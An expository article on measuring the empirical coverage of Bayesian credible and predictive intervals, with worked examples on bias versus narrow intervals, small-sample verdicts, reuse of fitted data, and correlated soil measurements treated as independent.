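# Empirical coverage of credible intervals: how it is measured, and what too-narrow intervals say about a model

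## What coverage measures and how it is computed

A credible interval is a range that, according to a Bayesian model, contains an unknown quantity with a stated probability. This probability, usually 95%, is called the interval's nominal level. The quantity may be a parameter, such as the average daily rainfall at a weather station, or an outcome not yet observed, such as next Tuesday's rainfall there. Empirical coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fell inside their intervals. If a model gives a 95% interval for each of 1,000 days, about 950 of the daily rainfall totals should fall inside. Under-coverage means that fewer do, by more than chance explains. It is evidence that some assumption behind the intervals is false.

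Computing coverage requires little beyond the intervals and the outcomes, and it works for epidemic forecasts as well as rainfall models. Interpreting coverage is harder because bad luck, a biased prediction, too little assumed noise and a bug in the code can all lower it, and the intervals from a model with a serious fault can still cover 95% of outcomes overall.

### From a fitted model to a count of hits

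A Bayesian model has two parts. The prior, $p(\theta)$, spreads probability over the possible values of the parameters $\theta$ before any data arrive. The sampling model, $p(y\mid\theta)$, gives the probability of data $y$ at each value of the parameters. Bayes's rule combines both with the observed data into the posterior, $p(\theta\mid y)$, whose spread is the parameter uncertainty. To predict a new observation $y_*$, one averages the sampling model over the posterior:

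$$p(y_*\mid y)=\int p(y_*\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta .$$

In *Posterior predictive assessment of model fitness via realized discrepancies*, Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) describe the posterior predictive distribution as the distribution of data that would appear if someone repeated today's experiment tomorrow, with the same model and the same unknown parameter value. A posterior predictive interval is a credible interval for such a new observation, so it accounts for both uncertainty about the parameters and noise in individual observations.

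Coverage checks on real data mostly concern predictions. *Goodness of fit*, a page of course notes from the University of British Columbia, points out that the true value of a parameter is unknown in a real analysis, so nobody can check whether it fell inside its interval. An observation, however, can be left out, predicted and then compared with its interval.

1. Set some observations aside before fitting. These are the held-out data.
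2. Fit the model to the rest and draw a large number of parameter values from the posterior, say 4,000.
3. For each held-out case, simulate one new outcome from the sampling model at each of the 4,000 parameter values.
4. Sort the simulated outcomes and take their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as the lower and upper ends of the interval, $l_i$ and $u_i$.
5. Count the held-out outcomes that lie inside and divide by their number $n$:

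$$\hat C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\,l_i\le y_i\le u_i\,\}.$$

With 4,000 independent draws, about 100 lie beyond each end of a 95% interval that leaves 2.5% on either side. The random error in each tail is then about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to matter in most applications. Such an interval is called equal-tailed, while a highest-density interval is the shortest one with the required probability. Coverage is computed the same way for both, but equal-tailed intervals have the advantage that a correct model should miss equally often above and below.

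Held-out data should match the model's intended use, so forecasts should be tested on observations that come after the data used for fitting. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) moved through the record from March 2022 to September 2024 in 133 weekly steps. At each step, they refitted their models to only the latest ten weeks of virus levels in wastewater, then compared 95% prediction intervals for the next one to four weeks with the values observed.

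### The interval for the mean is the wrong interval

People tend to skip step 3. If they compute the predicted mean for each of the 4,000 parameter draws and report the quantiles of those means, they get a valid credible interval for the mean. But that interval leaves out observation noise, so there is no reason to expect single observations to fall inside it 95% of the time.

Checking a credible interval for a mean against new observations can make a correct model look overconfident. With 100 independent observations, normal noise of standard deviation 1 and a flat prior on the mean, the posterior for the mean has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, so its 95% interval extends 0.196 either side of the sample average. A new observation differs from that average by an error with variance $1+0.01$, or a standard deviation of about 1.005, so it has about a 15% chance of falling inside the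 interval. The posterior predictive interval extends 1.97 either side and contains 95% of new observations. With 10,000 observations, the interval for the mean would be narrower still and contain less than 2% of new ones.

Experiments suggest that readers often confuse the precision of an estimate with the spread of individual outcomes. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered randomised experiments and found that showing only the precision can lead readers, including experts, to substantially misjudge what a result implies. In an earlier pair of experiments, *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw 95% confidence intervals for a mean overestimated a treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for the treatment, compared with people who saw 95% prediction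 intervals. A surprising coverage figure may therefore reflect the type of interval used, so that is the first thing to check.

### Why a correct model covers at the nominal level

Suppose the model is right in every part: nature draws $\theta$ from the prior, then draws the data $y$ and the new outcome $y_*$ from the sampling model at that $\theta$. For any data set $y$, the analyst builds the interval $C(y)$ to hold 95% of the posterior predictive probability, so $P(y_*\in C(y)\mid y)=0.95$. Averaging over all the data sets that could arise gives

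$$P\big(y_*\in C(y)\big)=\int P\big(y_*\in C(y)\mid y\big)\,p(y)\,dy=\int 0.95\;p(y)\,dy=0.95 .$$

The proof uses no large-sample approximation, so it holds for any number of observations. Replacing $y_*$ with $\theta$ proves the same result for parameters. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the manual for the Stan modelling software, derives the parameter result from the fact that when a parameter value is drawn from the prior and data are simulated from it, the value is also a draw from the posterior given those data. It is therefore no more likely to fall in the tails than any other posterior draw.

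This guarantee is an average over the prior, and coverage at a fixed parameter value can be quite different. Suppose the prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and there is a single observation $y$ with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is $y/2$, and the 95% interval for $\theta$ extends 1.39 on either side of it. The interval contains the true $\theta$ 99.4% of the time if $\theta$ is 0, 78% if it is 2, and 41% if it is 3. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, weighted by the prior, coverage is exactly 95%. Coverage of the 95% posterior predictive interval varies less, because much of that interval's width comes from observation noise, which the prior does not affect. It is 96.8%, 89.4% and 78.9% at the same three values.

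Particle physicists have long argued over this distinction. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, prove the average-coverage theorem but call it "of academic rather than practical interest" for their problem, an upper limit on the rate of a rare process, because very large rates dominate the average under their flat prior and physicists care about small ones. Their 90% limits happen never to under-cover in the simple version of the problem, but they warn that in other problems a 95% credible interval can have zero coverage at some parameter values. *Constructing confidence intervals for constrained parameters via valid prior-free inferential models* (2026) shows a milder failure in simulations, where the coverage of Bayesian intervals rises to a peak as the true parameter grows, drops well below the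 nominal level, and then slowly recovers.

The kind of coverage that matters depends on who relies on the interval. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) describes a laboratory that conducts a series of studies, each with its own true parameter value. If the prior matches the distribution of those values, the laboratory's intervals contain the true value at the nominal rate over the series, which is probably all the laboratory needs. A drug regulator may want coverage that holds for every possible true value. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines the frequentist guarantee as long-run coverage at or above the nominal level, notes that posterior predictive intervals may lack it, and says the stakes are highest in clinical trials under regulatory supervision. Heinrich and colleagues concede in a footnote that requiring coverage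 at every parameter value may be too cautious, because coverage dips at different values in different experiments.

When coverage is checked on real data, the data set comes from a single true parameter value, so a shortfall could in principle mean only that the prior made that value unlikely. More data rule out this explanation fairly quickly. In UBC's *Bayesian calibration*, another page of the same course, a simulation draws a success probability from a uniform distribution but computes the 90% intervals with a bell-shaped prior centred on 0.2. Coverage is too low with 10 launches and recovers as the number rises to 100 and 1,000. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains this recovery. It assumes a fixed number of parameters and a prior that gives some probability to the neighbourhood of the truth. It also assumes that the sampling model is right, and more data cannot correct a wrong model.

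### What the predictive variance leaves out

The law of total variance splits the spread of the posterior predictive distribution in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_*\mid y)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\theta\mid y}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y_*\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{stochastic variability}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta\mid y}\big(\mathbb E[y_*\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{parameter uncertainty}} .$$

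Stochastic variability is the scatter of outcomes that would remain if the model were right and its parameters known. The second term, parameter uncertainty, is the extra spread that comes from not knowing the parameters. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call the first aleatoric and the second epistemic, as is common in machine learning. In the example with 100 observations, the terms are 1 and 0.01, so parameter uncertainty is about 1% of the predictive variance. It shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

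Misspecification means that no setting of the parameters describes how the data arise. The formula for predictive variance doesn't include it, because both terms are averages under the posterior, which assigns probability only to versions of the model. Suppose the analyst fixed the noise at a standard deviation of 1 while the true figure is 1.43. The computed predictive variance is still $1+0.01$, but the squared prediction errors average $2.04+0.02$, about twice as much, and the gap remains when the sample grows to a million. Haußmann and colleagues therefore treat misspecification as a separate quantity, defined as the distance between the true distribution of outcomes and the closest one the model can produce. Only a change to the model reduces it. They also count a gap between the conditions under which the data arose and those under which someone applies the model, which the variance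 also omits. Detecting either gap requires comparing predictions with outcomes, because nothing computed from the posterior alone will show it.

If the noise level is a free parameter, fitting the model will raise it to absorb some of the model's error, so what the model treats as noise may be structure that a richer model would explain. Suppose a site has two seasons of equal length, with prediction errors of standard deviation 0.8 in the calm one and 1.17 in the stormy one, and the model has a single noise level. With enough data, the estimated noise level will be close to 1, and 95% intervals will cover 94.6% of all days, which is close to the target. But coverage will be 98.6% in the calm season and 90.7% in the stormy one, when the intervals probably matter more. Coverage within a subset of cases, such as a season, a region or a forecast horizon, is called conditional coverage, and it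 can be poor even when overall coverage is good.

### Bias, narrowness and the scores that separate them

A single coverage figure that falls short of the nominal level doesn't show what kind of error caused the shortfall. Suppose a model predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that its 95% interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96. If outcomes have the predicted spread but lie one standard deviation higher on average, coverage is 83%. Coverage is also 83% if outcomes are centred correctly but their standard deviation is 1.43. The first prediction needs shifting, while the second needs a wider interval. Counting the misses above and below the interval separately distinguishes the two cases.

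| Outcomes | Coverage | Misses below | Misses above | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 95.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.7 |
| One standard deviation higher | 83.0% | 0.15% | 16.9% | 7.5 |
| Errors 1.43 times as large | 83.0% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.4 |

The probability integral transform (PIT) value of an outcome is the probability that the predictive distribution gave to a result no larger than that outcome. It is written $\mathrm{PIT}_i=F_i(y_i)$, where $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution function of the prediction. An outcome at the predicted median has a PIT value of 0.5, and one at the predicted 99th percentile has a value of 0.99. When the predictive distribution is correct and continuous, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. *LOO-PIT* (2024) derives this by a change of variables. The transform stretches the axis in proportion to the density $p$, so the density of the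 transformed value is $p/p=1$. An outcome lies inside the central 95% interval exactly when its PIT value is between 0.025 and 0.975, and the same reasoning applies to other central intervals, so a histogram of PIT values shows the coverage of the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals together.

The shape of the histogram indicates what is wrong with the predictions. Intervals that are too narrow leave too many outcomes in both tails, which makes the histogram U-shaped, while intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. Values cluster near 1 when predictions are too low and near 0 when they are too high. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) reverses these last two patterns, which does not follow from its own definition. Weather forecasters use a closely related plot, the rank histogram.

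Neither coverage nor the PIT rewards a forecaster for being informative. Someone could issue an infinitely wide interval on nineteen days out of twenty and an absurd one on the twentieth, and so cover exactly 95%. The interval score puts a price on width. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$, it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\},$$

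and lower is better. A 95% interval has $\alpha=0.05$, so every unit by which an outcome misses the interval costs as much as 40 units of width. The number is not arbitrary. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the score every time, and saves 40 times as much whenever the outcome lies above. Cost and saving balance when outcomes lie above one time in 40, which is 2.5%, and that is where the upper end belongs. A forecaster who wants a low average score therefore does best to report honest quantiles. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

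The score is a sum, so its parts can also be read separately. In the biased case in the table, almost all of the penalty comes from outcomes above the interval (3.6, against 0.02 for outcomes below it), while in the other case the penalty is 2.2 on each side. The weighted interval score, now common in epidemic forecasting, averages the score over several nominal levels, with suitable weights and a term for the median.

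Coverage and the weighted interval score can favor different models, because coverage tests whether the stated uncertainty is right, not how useful the forecasts are. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead influenza forecasts for the 2016–17 American season from two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and KCDE's covered all of them, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to 80%. But the two models' intervals were about equally wide on average, and KCDE incurred no penalty for misses, so it had the better weighted interval score (0.25 against 0.35, where lower is better). A forecaster choosing between the two would want KCDE, perhaps after narrowing its intervals.

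### How many outcomes a verdict needs

An observed coverage is a proportion, and it has the sampling error of a proportion. If hits are independent and the true coverage is $c$, the binomial standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat C)=\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{n}} .$$

If true coverage is 95%, the standard error of measured coverage is 5.8 percentage points with 14 independent outcomes, 2.2 with 100, 1.0 with 500 and 0.2 with 10,000. A hundred outcomes are therefore too few to reliably distinguish 93% coverage from 95%.

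Simulation studies face the same limit, though they can run more repetitions. *A Bayesian accelerated failure time model for interval censored three-state screening outcomes* (2021) tests its 95% intervals on 500 simulated data sets per condition, where the true parameters are known. After adjusting for its many comparisons, the paper treats any coverage down to 90.8% as compatible with 95%. For a single comparison, the same calculation would give a cut-off of about 92.7%. An analyst who picks out the lowest of dozens of coverage rates needs the more lenient cut-off.

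Real forecasts can often be checked against far fewer outcomes. In *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, Temfack and Wyse (2026) fitted a Bayesian model to daily COVID-19 cases in Ireland, split into four age groups, from March to 17 July 2022. They then compared its 95% posterior predictive intervals with the daily counts for the next 14 days. The intervals contained 13 of the 14 counts for ages 25–44, 12 for ages 0–24, and 11 for each of the two older groups, 45–64 and 65 and over. Eleven of 14 is 78.6%, well below the nominal 95%.

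Three misses are less damning than the percentage. With 14 outcomes no count gives 95% anyway: the possible results go from 100% to 92.9% to 85.7% to 78.6%. Under a correct model with independent days, the chance of three or more misses is

$$1-\big(0.95^{14}+14\cdot 0.05\cdot 0.95^{13}+91\cdot 0.05^2\cdot 0.95^{12}\big)\approx 0.03 .$$

The standard error is a poor guide here because the normal approximation behind it fails with so few expected misses. It is better to add up the binomial probabilities directly. *Calibration plot for predictive distribution, PPC*, a thread on the Stan users' forum, gives another convenient method, which uses 95% intervals of a Beta distribution as error bars. The distribution's parameters are the number of hits plus one and the number of misses plus one. For 11 hits and 3 misses, the bar runs from about 52% to 92%. This narrowly excludes 95% and is consistent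 with both a bad model and a nearly adequate one.

There is some evidence of under-coverage in the older groups, but its strength depends on whether the outcomes are independent. If they are, and the intervals have true 95% coverage, the chance that at least one of the four groups has three or more misses is about 11%, so singling out the worst group proves little. But two groups had that many misses, and coverage was below 95% in all four. Pooled, there were 9 misses in 56 outcomes, and the chance of at least that many is only about 0.2% under the same assumptions. Independence is doubtful, though, because all 56 outcomes followed a single forecast date, and one wrong guess about the trend can push many days out of their intervals together.

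Temfack and Wyse advise caution over coverage percentages calculated from only 14 days, and report that the forecasts ran slightly too high. This may have happened because the model held each group's susceptibility to infection fixed from 17 July onward, while the estimates were still falling from a peak in June. If so, the coverage problem is at least partly due to bias, which wider intervals alone would hide. Forecasts from more start dates would test this better than more days of forecasts from the same date.

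### Why checks on the fitted data flatter the model

This calculation assumes that the outcomes were not used to fit the model. Analysts often check coverage on the fitted data anyway, because data are scarce and software will produce predictions for those observations. But fitting moves the model's predictions towards the observations it uses, so those observations sit closer to their predictions than new ones would.

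Measuring coverage on the data used to fit the model can make intervals that are too narrow look too wide. One example is a regression with 50 coefficients and 100 observations, in which every observation has the same influence on the fit. The prior on the coefficients is flat, and the analyst fixes the noise standard deviation at 1. Half of the noise in each observation then goes into its own fitted value. If the model is correct, the residuals have variance 0.5, while the predictive distribution at the same points has variance 1.5, so 99.9% of the fitted observations lie inside their 95% intervals. If the real noise standard deviation is 1.43 instead, coverage on the fitted data is still 98%, and the analyst might even conclude that the intervals are too wide. When each observation is predicted by a model fitted to the other 99, coverage is only 83%.

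In the forum thread, the user who proposed the Beta error bars had found that about 55% of the observations fell inside the model's 50% intervals. The model had been fitted to those same observations, which could explain the excess, as two replies said. Noise with heavier tails than the model allows could also explain it, and the plot cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The classical posterior predictive check has the same weakness. Gelman and colleagues compute a summary of the observed data and the same summary for many data sets simulated from the posterior predictive distribution. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. Under a true model, these p-values tend to cluster around 0.5 instead of following the uniform distribution one might expect. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. In *Two simple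 examples for understanding posterior p-values*, Gelman (2013) describes one case where the check's low power to reject a model is desirable and another where the check seems inappropriate, and concludes that the answer depends on the application. The problem is clearer for coverage, because a 95% interval has a definite meaning for new observations, and the data used to fit the model are not new.

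A failure on the fitted data is strong evidence against the model, because the check is biased in the model's favour. In the 1996 paper's brain scan example, with 22,464 detector counts, the best-fitting image left a discrepancy of about 30,000. Anything above roughly 23,000 was enough to reject the model, so no held-out data were needed.

Leave-one-out checks remove the double use without giving up much data. For each observation $y_i$, the analyst uses the posterior from all the others, $y_{-i}$, and computes the PIT value from that prediction:

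$$\mathrm{PIT}^{\mathrm{loo}}_i=P\big(\tilde y_i\le y_i\mid y_{-i}\big),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is a new outcome under the same conditions as $y_i$. The prediction no longer leans towards $y_i$, and the values spread out as they should. Fitting the model once per observation would be slow, but a reweighting of the draws from the full posterior (Pareto-smoothed importance sampling) usually gives a good approximation from a single fit. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, recommend leave-one-out PIT plots as the formal check of calibration for continuous data, above all for flexible models with few observations. Without them, they note, PIT values sit too close to 0.5 even when the model is well calibrated.

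Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that the effect of using the data twice depends mainly on the ratio of the effective number of parameters to the number of observations. When this ratio is near zero, ordinary and leave-one-out PIT values agree closely, and either can be used. In the regression above, the ratio is one half. If the model is misspecified, both kinds of PIT value converge, as data accumulate, to those of the best-fitting wrong model, which are generally not uniform. A large sample with few parameters will therefore usually reveal the misspecification even when the analyst reuses the data. Reusing the data is riskiest when a complex model is fitted to a small sample.

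Leave-one-out PIT values are dependent even under a true model, because any two of the fits share nearly all their data. Tesso and Vehtari show that the dependence falls as the sample grows and rises with the complexity of the model. Standard tests of uniformity assume independence, and here they reject too rarely and let some faulty models pass. They propose three tests that allow for the dependence and have much better power in their experiments. For time series, they point to a variant that predicts each observation from its past alone. This is usually the better choice when the model is meant for forecasting, because an observation is much easier to predict when the fit includes its neighbours on both sides than when it includes only the past.

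## A worked example: one hundred correlated measurements treated as independent

A model can pass a leave-one-out check and still give 95% intervals for the mean that miss 42% of the time. A weak correlation that the model leaves out is enough. Suppose a survey team measures soil carbon at 100 points in one region, in order to estimate the average across all regions of that type. Each measurement is a sum of three parts:

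$$y_i=\mu+b+e_i .$$

Here $\mu$ is the underlying mean across regions, $b$ is this region's deviation from that mean, and $e_i$ is local noise, independent from point to point. The variance of $b$ is 0.05 and that of $e_i$ is 0.95, so each measurement has a total variance of 1, which the team knows. Any two measurements share only the random term $b$, so their covariance is 0.05. Their correlation is also 0.05 because each measurement has variance 1.

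The team's model has no $b$. It treats the measurements as 100 independent draws with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. With a flat prior on $\mu$, the 95% interval again extends 0.196 on either side of the sample mean.

A correlation of 0.05 is realistic, though too weak to see in a scatter plot. Watson (2020), in *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation*, cites two analyses of household surveys that found correlations of 0.01 to 0.05 between people in the same cluster. Researchers commonly plan surveys and trials with values in that range.

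### What the correlation does to the mean

The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. With $n$ measurements of variance 1 and a correlation $\rho$ between every pair,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{n+n(n-1)\rho}{n^2}=\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}=\frac{1+99\times 0.05}{100}=0.0595 .$$

The 100 variances add up to 100, and the 9,900 covariances, at 0.05 each, add up to 495. The model omits the covariances, so it puts the variance of the sample mean at 100/100², or 0.01, and the standard deviation at 0.1. The real variance is 595/100², which gives a standard deviation of 0.244. The interval's half-width of 0.196 is therefore only 0.80 standard deviations. A normal variable falls that close to its mean 58% of the time, so the interval's coverage is 58%.

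Correlation multiplies the variance of an average by $1+(n-1)\rho$ relative to independent data. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and here it is 5.95. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent measurements that would estimate the mean equally well. The team's 100 measurements have an effective sample size of 16.8. Another hundred from the same region would raise it only to 18.3, and it could never exceed $1/\rho=20$, however many more the team took there. The model's interval would still keep shrinking, and with 10,000 measurements it would cover $\mu$ 7% of the time.

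Economists call the same expression the Moulton factor. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) apply it to regression coefficients, where $\rho$ is the within-cluster correlation of the product of the predictor and the error. They warn that ignoring even very small correlations can cause large mistakes when clusters are large, because the number of pairs of observations grows with the square of the cluster's size.

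In spatial data, correlation usually fades with distance, and that changes the arithmetic. Alegría, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data*, give a general formula that they credit to Griffith (2005):

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{ij}},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between points $i$ and $j$. The result is $n$ for independent points and 1 for perfectly correlated ones. For the soil survey it is $10{,}000/595=16.8$, as before. Now put the 100 points along a line, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours that halves at each further step. The design effect is then about $1+2(0.5+0.25+\dots)=3$, and it stays near 3 however long the line becomes. *M-CaStLe* (2026), a paper on causal structure in gridded data, states the general rule: when correlation decays fast enough, dependence reduces the effective sample size only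 by a constant factor. Beyond about 40 points, a correlation of 0.05 between all pairs therefore does more damage than one of 0.5 between neighbours that soon dies out.

Methods built for correlation that fades may not help when the correlation is constant. In *Spatial Correlation Robust Inference*, Müller and Watson (2021) construct confidence intervals that keep their coverage in large samples whenever the average correlation between pairs shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In the soil survey, that average stays at 0.05. They also prove some results for stronger correlation, but only within a restricted class.

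### Single points pass, averages fail

The team might check its model with posterior predictive intervals for new measurements. The model's predictive variance for one point is $1+0.01$. If the new point lies in the same region, $b$ is in both the point and the sample mean, so it cancels from the prediction error. The error then has variance $0.95+0.0095=0.9595$, and coverage is 95.6%. In a new region nothing cancels, the variance is $1+0.0595=1.0595$, and coverage is 94.4%. Distinguishing 94.4% from 95% by two standard errors would take about 6,000 independent outcomes.

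For the average of 100 points in a new region, however, the prediction error has variance $0.0595+0.0595=0.119$, while the model calculates $0.01+0.01=0.02$. The model's variance is again too low by a factor of 5.95, so coverage is again 58%.

| Quantity | Error s.d. in the model | Actual error s.d. | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying mean $\mu$ | 0.100 | 0.244 | 58% |
| One new point, same region | 1.005 | 0.980 | 95.6% |
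| One new point, new region | 1.005 | 1.029 | 94.4% |
| Average of 10 points, new region | 0.332 | 0.452 | 85% |
| Average of 100 points, new region | 0.141 | 0.345 | 58% |
| Average of 100 new points, same region | 0.141 | 0.138 | 95.6% |

Local noise makes up 95% of the variance of a single point, so an error in the regional variance, which is the other 5%, barely affects coverage at single points. Averaging 100 points divides the local variance by 100 but leaves the regional variance unchanged. A total is the average multiplied by the number of points, so its coverage is the same as the average's. Point-by-point coverage can therefore look excellent even when a model's totals, averages and parameter estimates are badly overconfident.

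As the last row shows, a landowner who only wants to know the carbon in this one region can use the model safely, because the region's own mean is $\mu+b$ and the sample mean differs from it only by averaged local noise. The intervals fail when someone uses them to draw conclusions about other regions.

Makers of environmental maps run into this problem when they add up pixels. Wadoux and Heuvelink (2023), in *Uncertainty of spatial averages and totals of natural resource maps*, found published estimates of soil carbon, forest carbon fluxes and dryland element stocks that ignored correlation between map errors or assumed there was none. On a fine map, that assumption removes nearly all of the calculated error in a national total. Some error should cancel even when the correlation is included. In their map of topsoil carbon in France, which includes it, the relative error fell from 74% at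 a single point to 11% for a department, 5% for a region and 1% for the country.

How much of the error cancels in an average depends on how correlated the errors are. In *Scientists yet to consider spatial correlation in assessing uncertainty of spatial averages* (2025), Wadoux and Heuvelink simulated 1,000 error maps and averaged them over squares of increasing size. Going from 100 to 129,600 square kilometres cut the variance of the average error by 99.9% when errors were independent and by 91.6% when they were correlated, so many times more variance remained when they were correlated. Wadoux and Heuvelink also describe adding standard deviations and adding variances as mistakes that usually overstate uncertainty. For a total, only adding standard deviations usually does. That method is correct when errors are perfectly correlated, whereas adding variances is correct when they are independent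 and understates uncertainty when they are positively correlated.

Intervals for averages can also under-cover because the model omits individual-level noise. *Spatial Aggregation with Respect to a Population Distribution* (2022) compares three ways of turning predictions at points into predictions for areas. The method that included chance variation in outcomes within a finite population gave 95% intervals with 94% coverage. The other two gave 88% and 86% coverage.

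### Which held-out data expose the fault

No analysis of one region can reveal the regional component, because every measurement contains the same $b$. The data depend on $\mu$ and $b$ only through their sum, so a mean of 10 with a regional difference of 0.2 produces the same measurements as a mean of 10.2 with no difference. The only trace of the component is the variance within the region, which is 0.95 instead of the model's 1. With 100 points, the standard error of an estimated variance is about 0.13, so this discrepancy would go unnoticed. A team that did not know the total variance would estimate it at about 0.95 and see no discrepancy at all.

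Holding out random points doesn't reveal the problem. If the team fits the model to 80 points and predicts the other 20, both groups contain $b$, so it cancels. Coverage is 95.6% for both the single points and their average. Leave-one-out checks give the same figure.

With data from several regions, the team can detect the problem by scoring region averages instead of single points. Suppose there are 20 regions with 100 points each, and the model treats all 2,000 points as independent draws around one mean. Single points left out at random still fall inside their intervals about 95% of the time. So do single points from a region left out as a whole, because their total variance is 1, as the model assumes. But if the team leaves out each region in turn and predicts its average, only 58% of the averages fall inside their intervals. Twenty averages are enough to detect this, because a correct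 model would miss four or more of them less than 2% of the time, while this one would do so about 99% of the time.

Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, stress that predicting a new observation in a known group differs from predicting all the observations of a new group. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) explains that when a group is left out, the only information about its effect comes from what the model has learned about groups in general. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) similarly argues that leave-one-out checks test interpolation more than prediction, and proposes an automatic way to choose the points to remove along with each target. Adin, Krainski and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic cross-validation in structured models*, apply that method to spatial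 data. Blocked cross-validation, which leaves out patches of a map, rests on the same idea.

Leaving out whole groups takes more computation. Leave-one-out checks can reweight the posterior draws instead of refitting the model, but this often fails for whole groups because the draws of a region's effect come from a posterior already fitted to that region's data. Draws that fit those data badly are rare and need very large weights, so a handful can determine the result. Riha and colleagues compared 11 strategies for estimating the log probability density that a model assigns to a left-out group. Integrating over the group's effect before reweighting made the estimates much more reliable. With 20 regions and a simple model, it is easier to fit the model 20 times.

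### Adding a regional effect, and how many regions it needs

The standard remedy is to put the missing component into the model. For point $i$ in region $j$,

$$y_{ij}=\mu+b_j+e_{ij},\qquad b_j\sim N(0,\tau^2),\qquad e_{ij}\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The $b_j$ are called random effects because the model treats them as draws from a common distribution whose variance it estimates. As in the example, the model gives every pair of measurements from the same region the same correlation, $\rho=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. If the team knew that $\tau^2$ was 0.05, its interval for $\mu$ from one region would extend 0.478 either side of the estimate instead of 0.196, and would have 95% coverage. The interval would be 2.4 times as wide because it would account for the uncertainty from sampling only one region.

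With $J$ regions of $n$ points each, the variance of the overall mean is $(\tau^2+\sigma^2/n)/J$. For ten regions of 100 points, this is 0.0060. Collecting ten times as many points in the same regions would lower it only to 0.0051, while spreading the original 1,000 points over 20 regions would lower it to 0.0035. Watson finds the same pattern when correlation decreases with distance. In one of his examples, 20 people in a single cluster are equivalent to 10.8 independent people, and ten in each of two clusters are equivalent to 14.6.

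The number of regions also limits how precisely $\tau^2$ can be estimated. One region provides essentially no information about $\tau^2$, so the width of the interval for $\mu$ depends on the prior for $\tau^2$. When the true value is 0.05 and each region has 100 points, the usual estimate (restricted maximum likelihood) is zero 31% of the time with two regions and 4% of the time with five. An estimate of zero makes the model equivalent to the one that assumes independence. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* describes this problem and recommends at least five groups.

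Even with five regions, an interval can cover the true mean too rarely. Suppose the team estimates the variance of the overall mean from the spread of the regional averages, then multiplies the standard error by 1.96 as if the estimate were exact. Coverage is 70% with two regions, 88% with five, 92% with ten and 93.5% with twenty. Replacing 1.96 with the value from a $t$ distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom restores 95% coverage in this idealized example, but the multiplier rises to 2.78 for five regions and 12.7 for two. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) notes that standard software uses this $t$ distribution for clustered data, and that the results can be unreliable when clusters are few or very uneven. A Bayesian analysis widens the interval by averaging over the plausible values of $\tau^2$, but with a handful of regions the amount of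 widening depends largely on the prior.

More complicated models may need more groups. In the simulations of *Adequate Sample Sizes for a Three-Level Growth Model*, 95% intervals for the coefficients of a group-level predictor contained the true values about 90% to 92% of the time with 30 groups, and 93% to 95% of the time with 100.

Some ecologists worry less about small numbers of groups. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, simulated data with fewer than five groups and found little harm to the estimates of fixed effects, the coefficients that all groups share, although the variance between groups was hard to estimate. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, examined two to eight groups and also warn that the variance estimate can be imprecise. Gomes's result is reassuring for comparisons within a region, such as carbon on slopes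 against carbon in valleys, because $b_j$ cancels from them, but not for estimates of the overall mean $\mu$, where $b_j$ remains.

An alternative is to give every region its own free mean, called a fixed effect. MacKinnon and colleagues show that this removes all of the correlation if the equal-correlation model is true, but it provides no distribution for predicting an unvisited region. They also think the equal-correlation model is almost certainly too simple. A teacher, for example, may affect some pupils in a class more than others, so the pupils' results stay correlated after the class average is removed. They advise combining fixed effects with standard errors that allow any pattern of correlation within clusters. The analyst still has to choose the right clusters. If the correlation extends across whole districts and the analyst groups by village, the intervals will be too narrow,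 and a larger sample from the same districts makes the problem worse.

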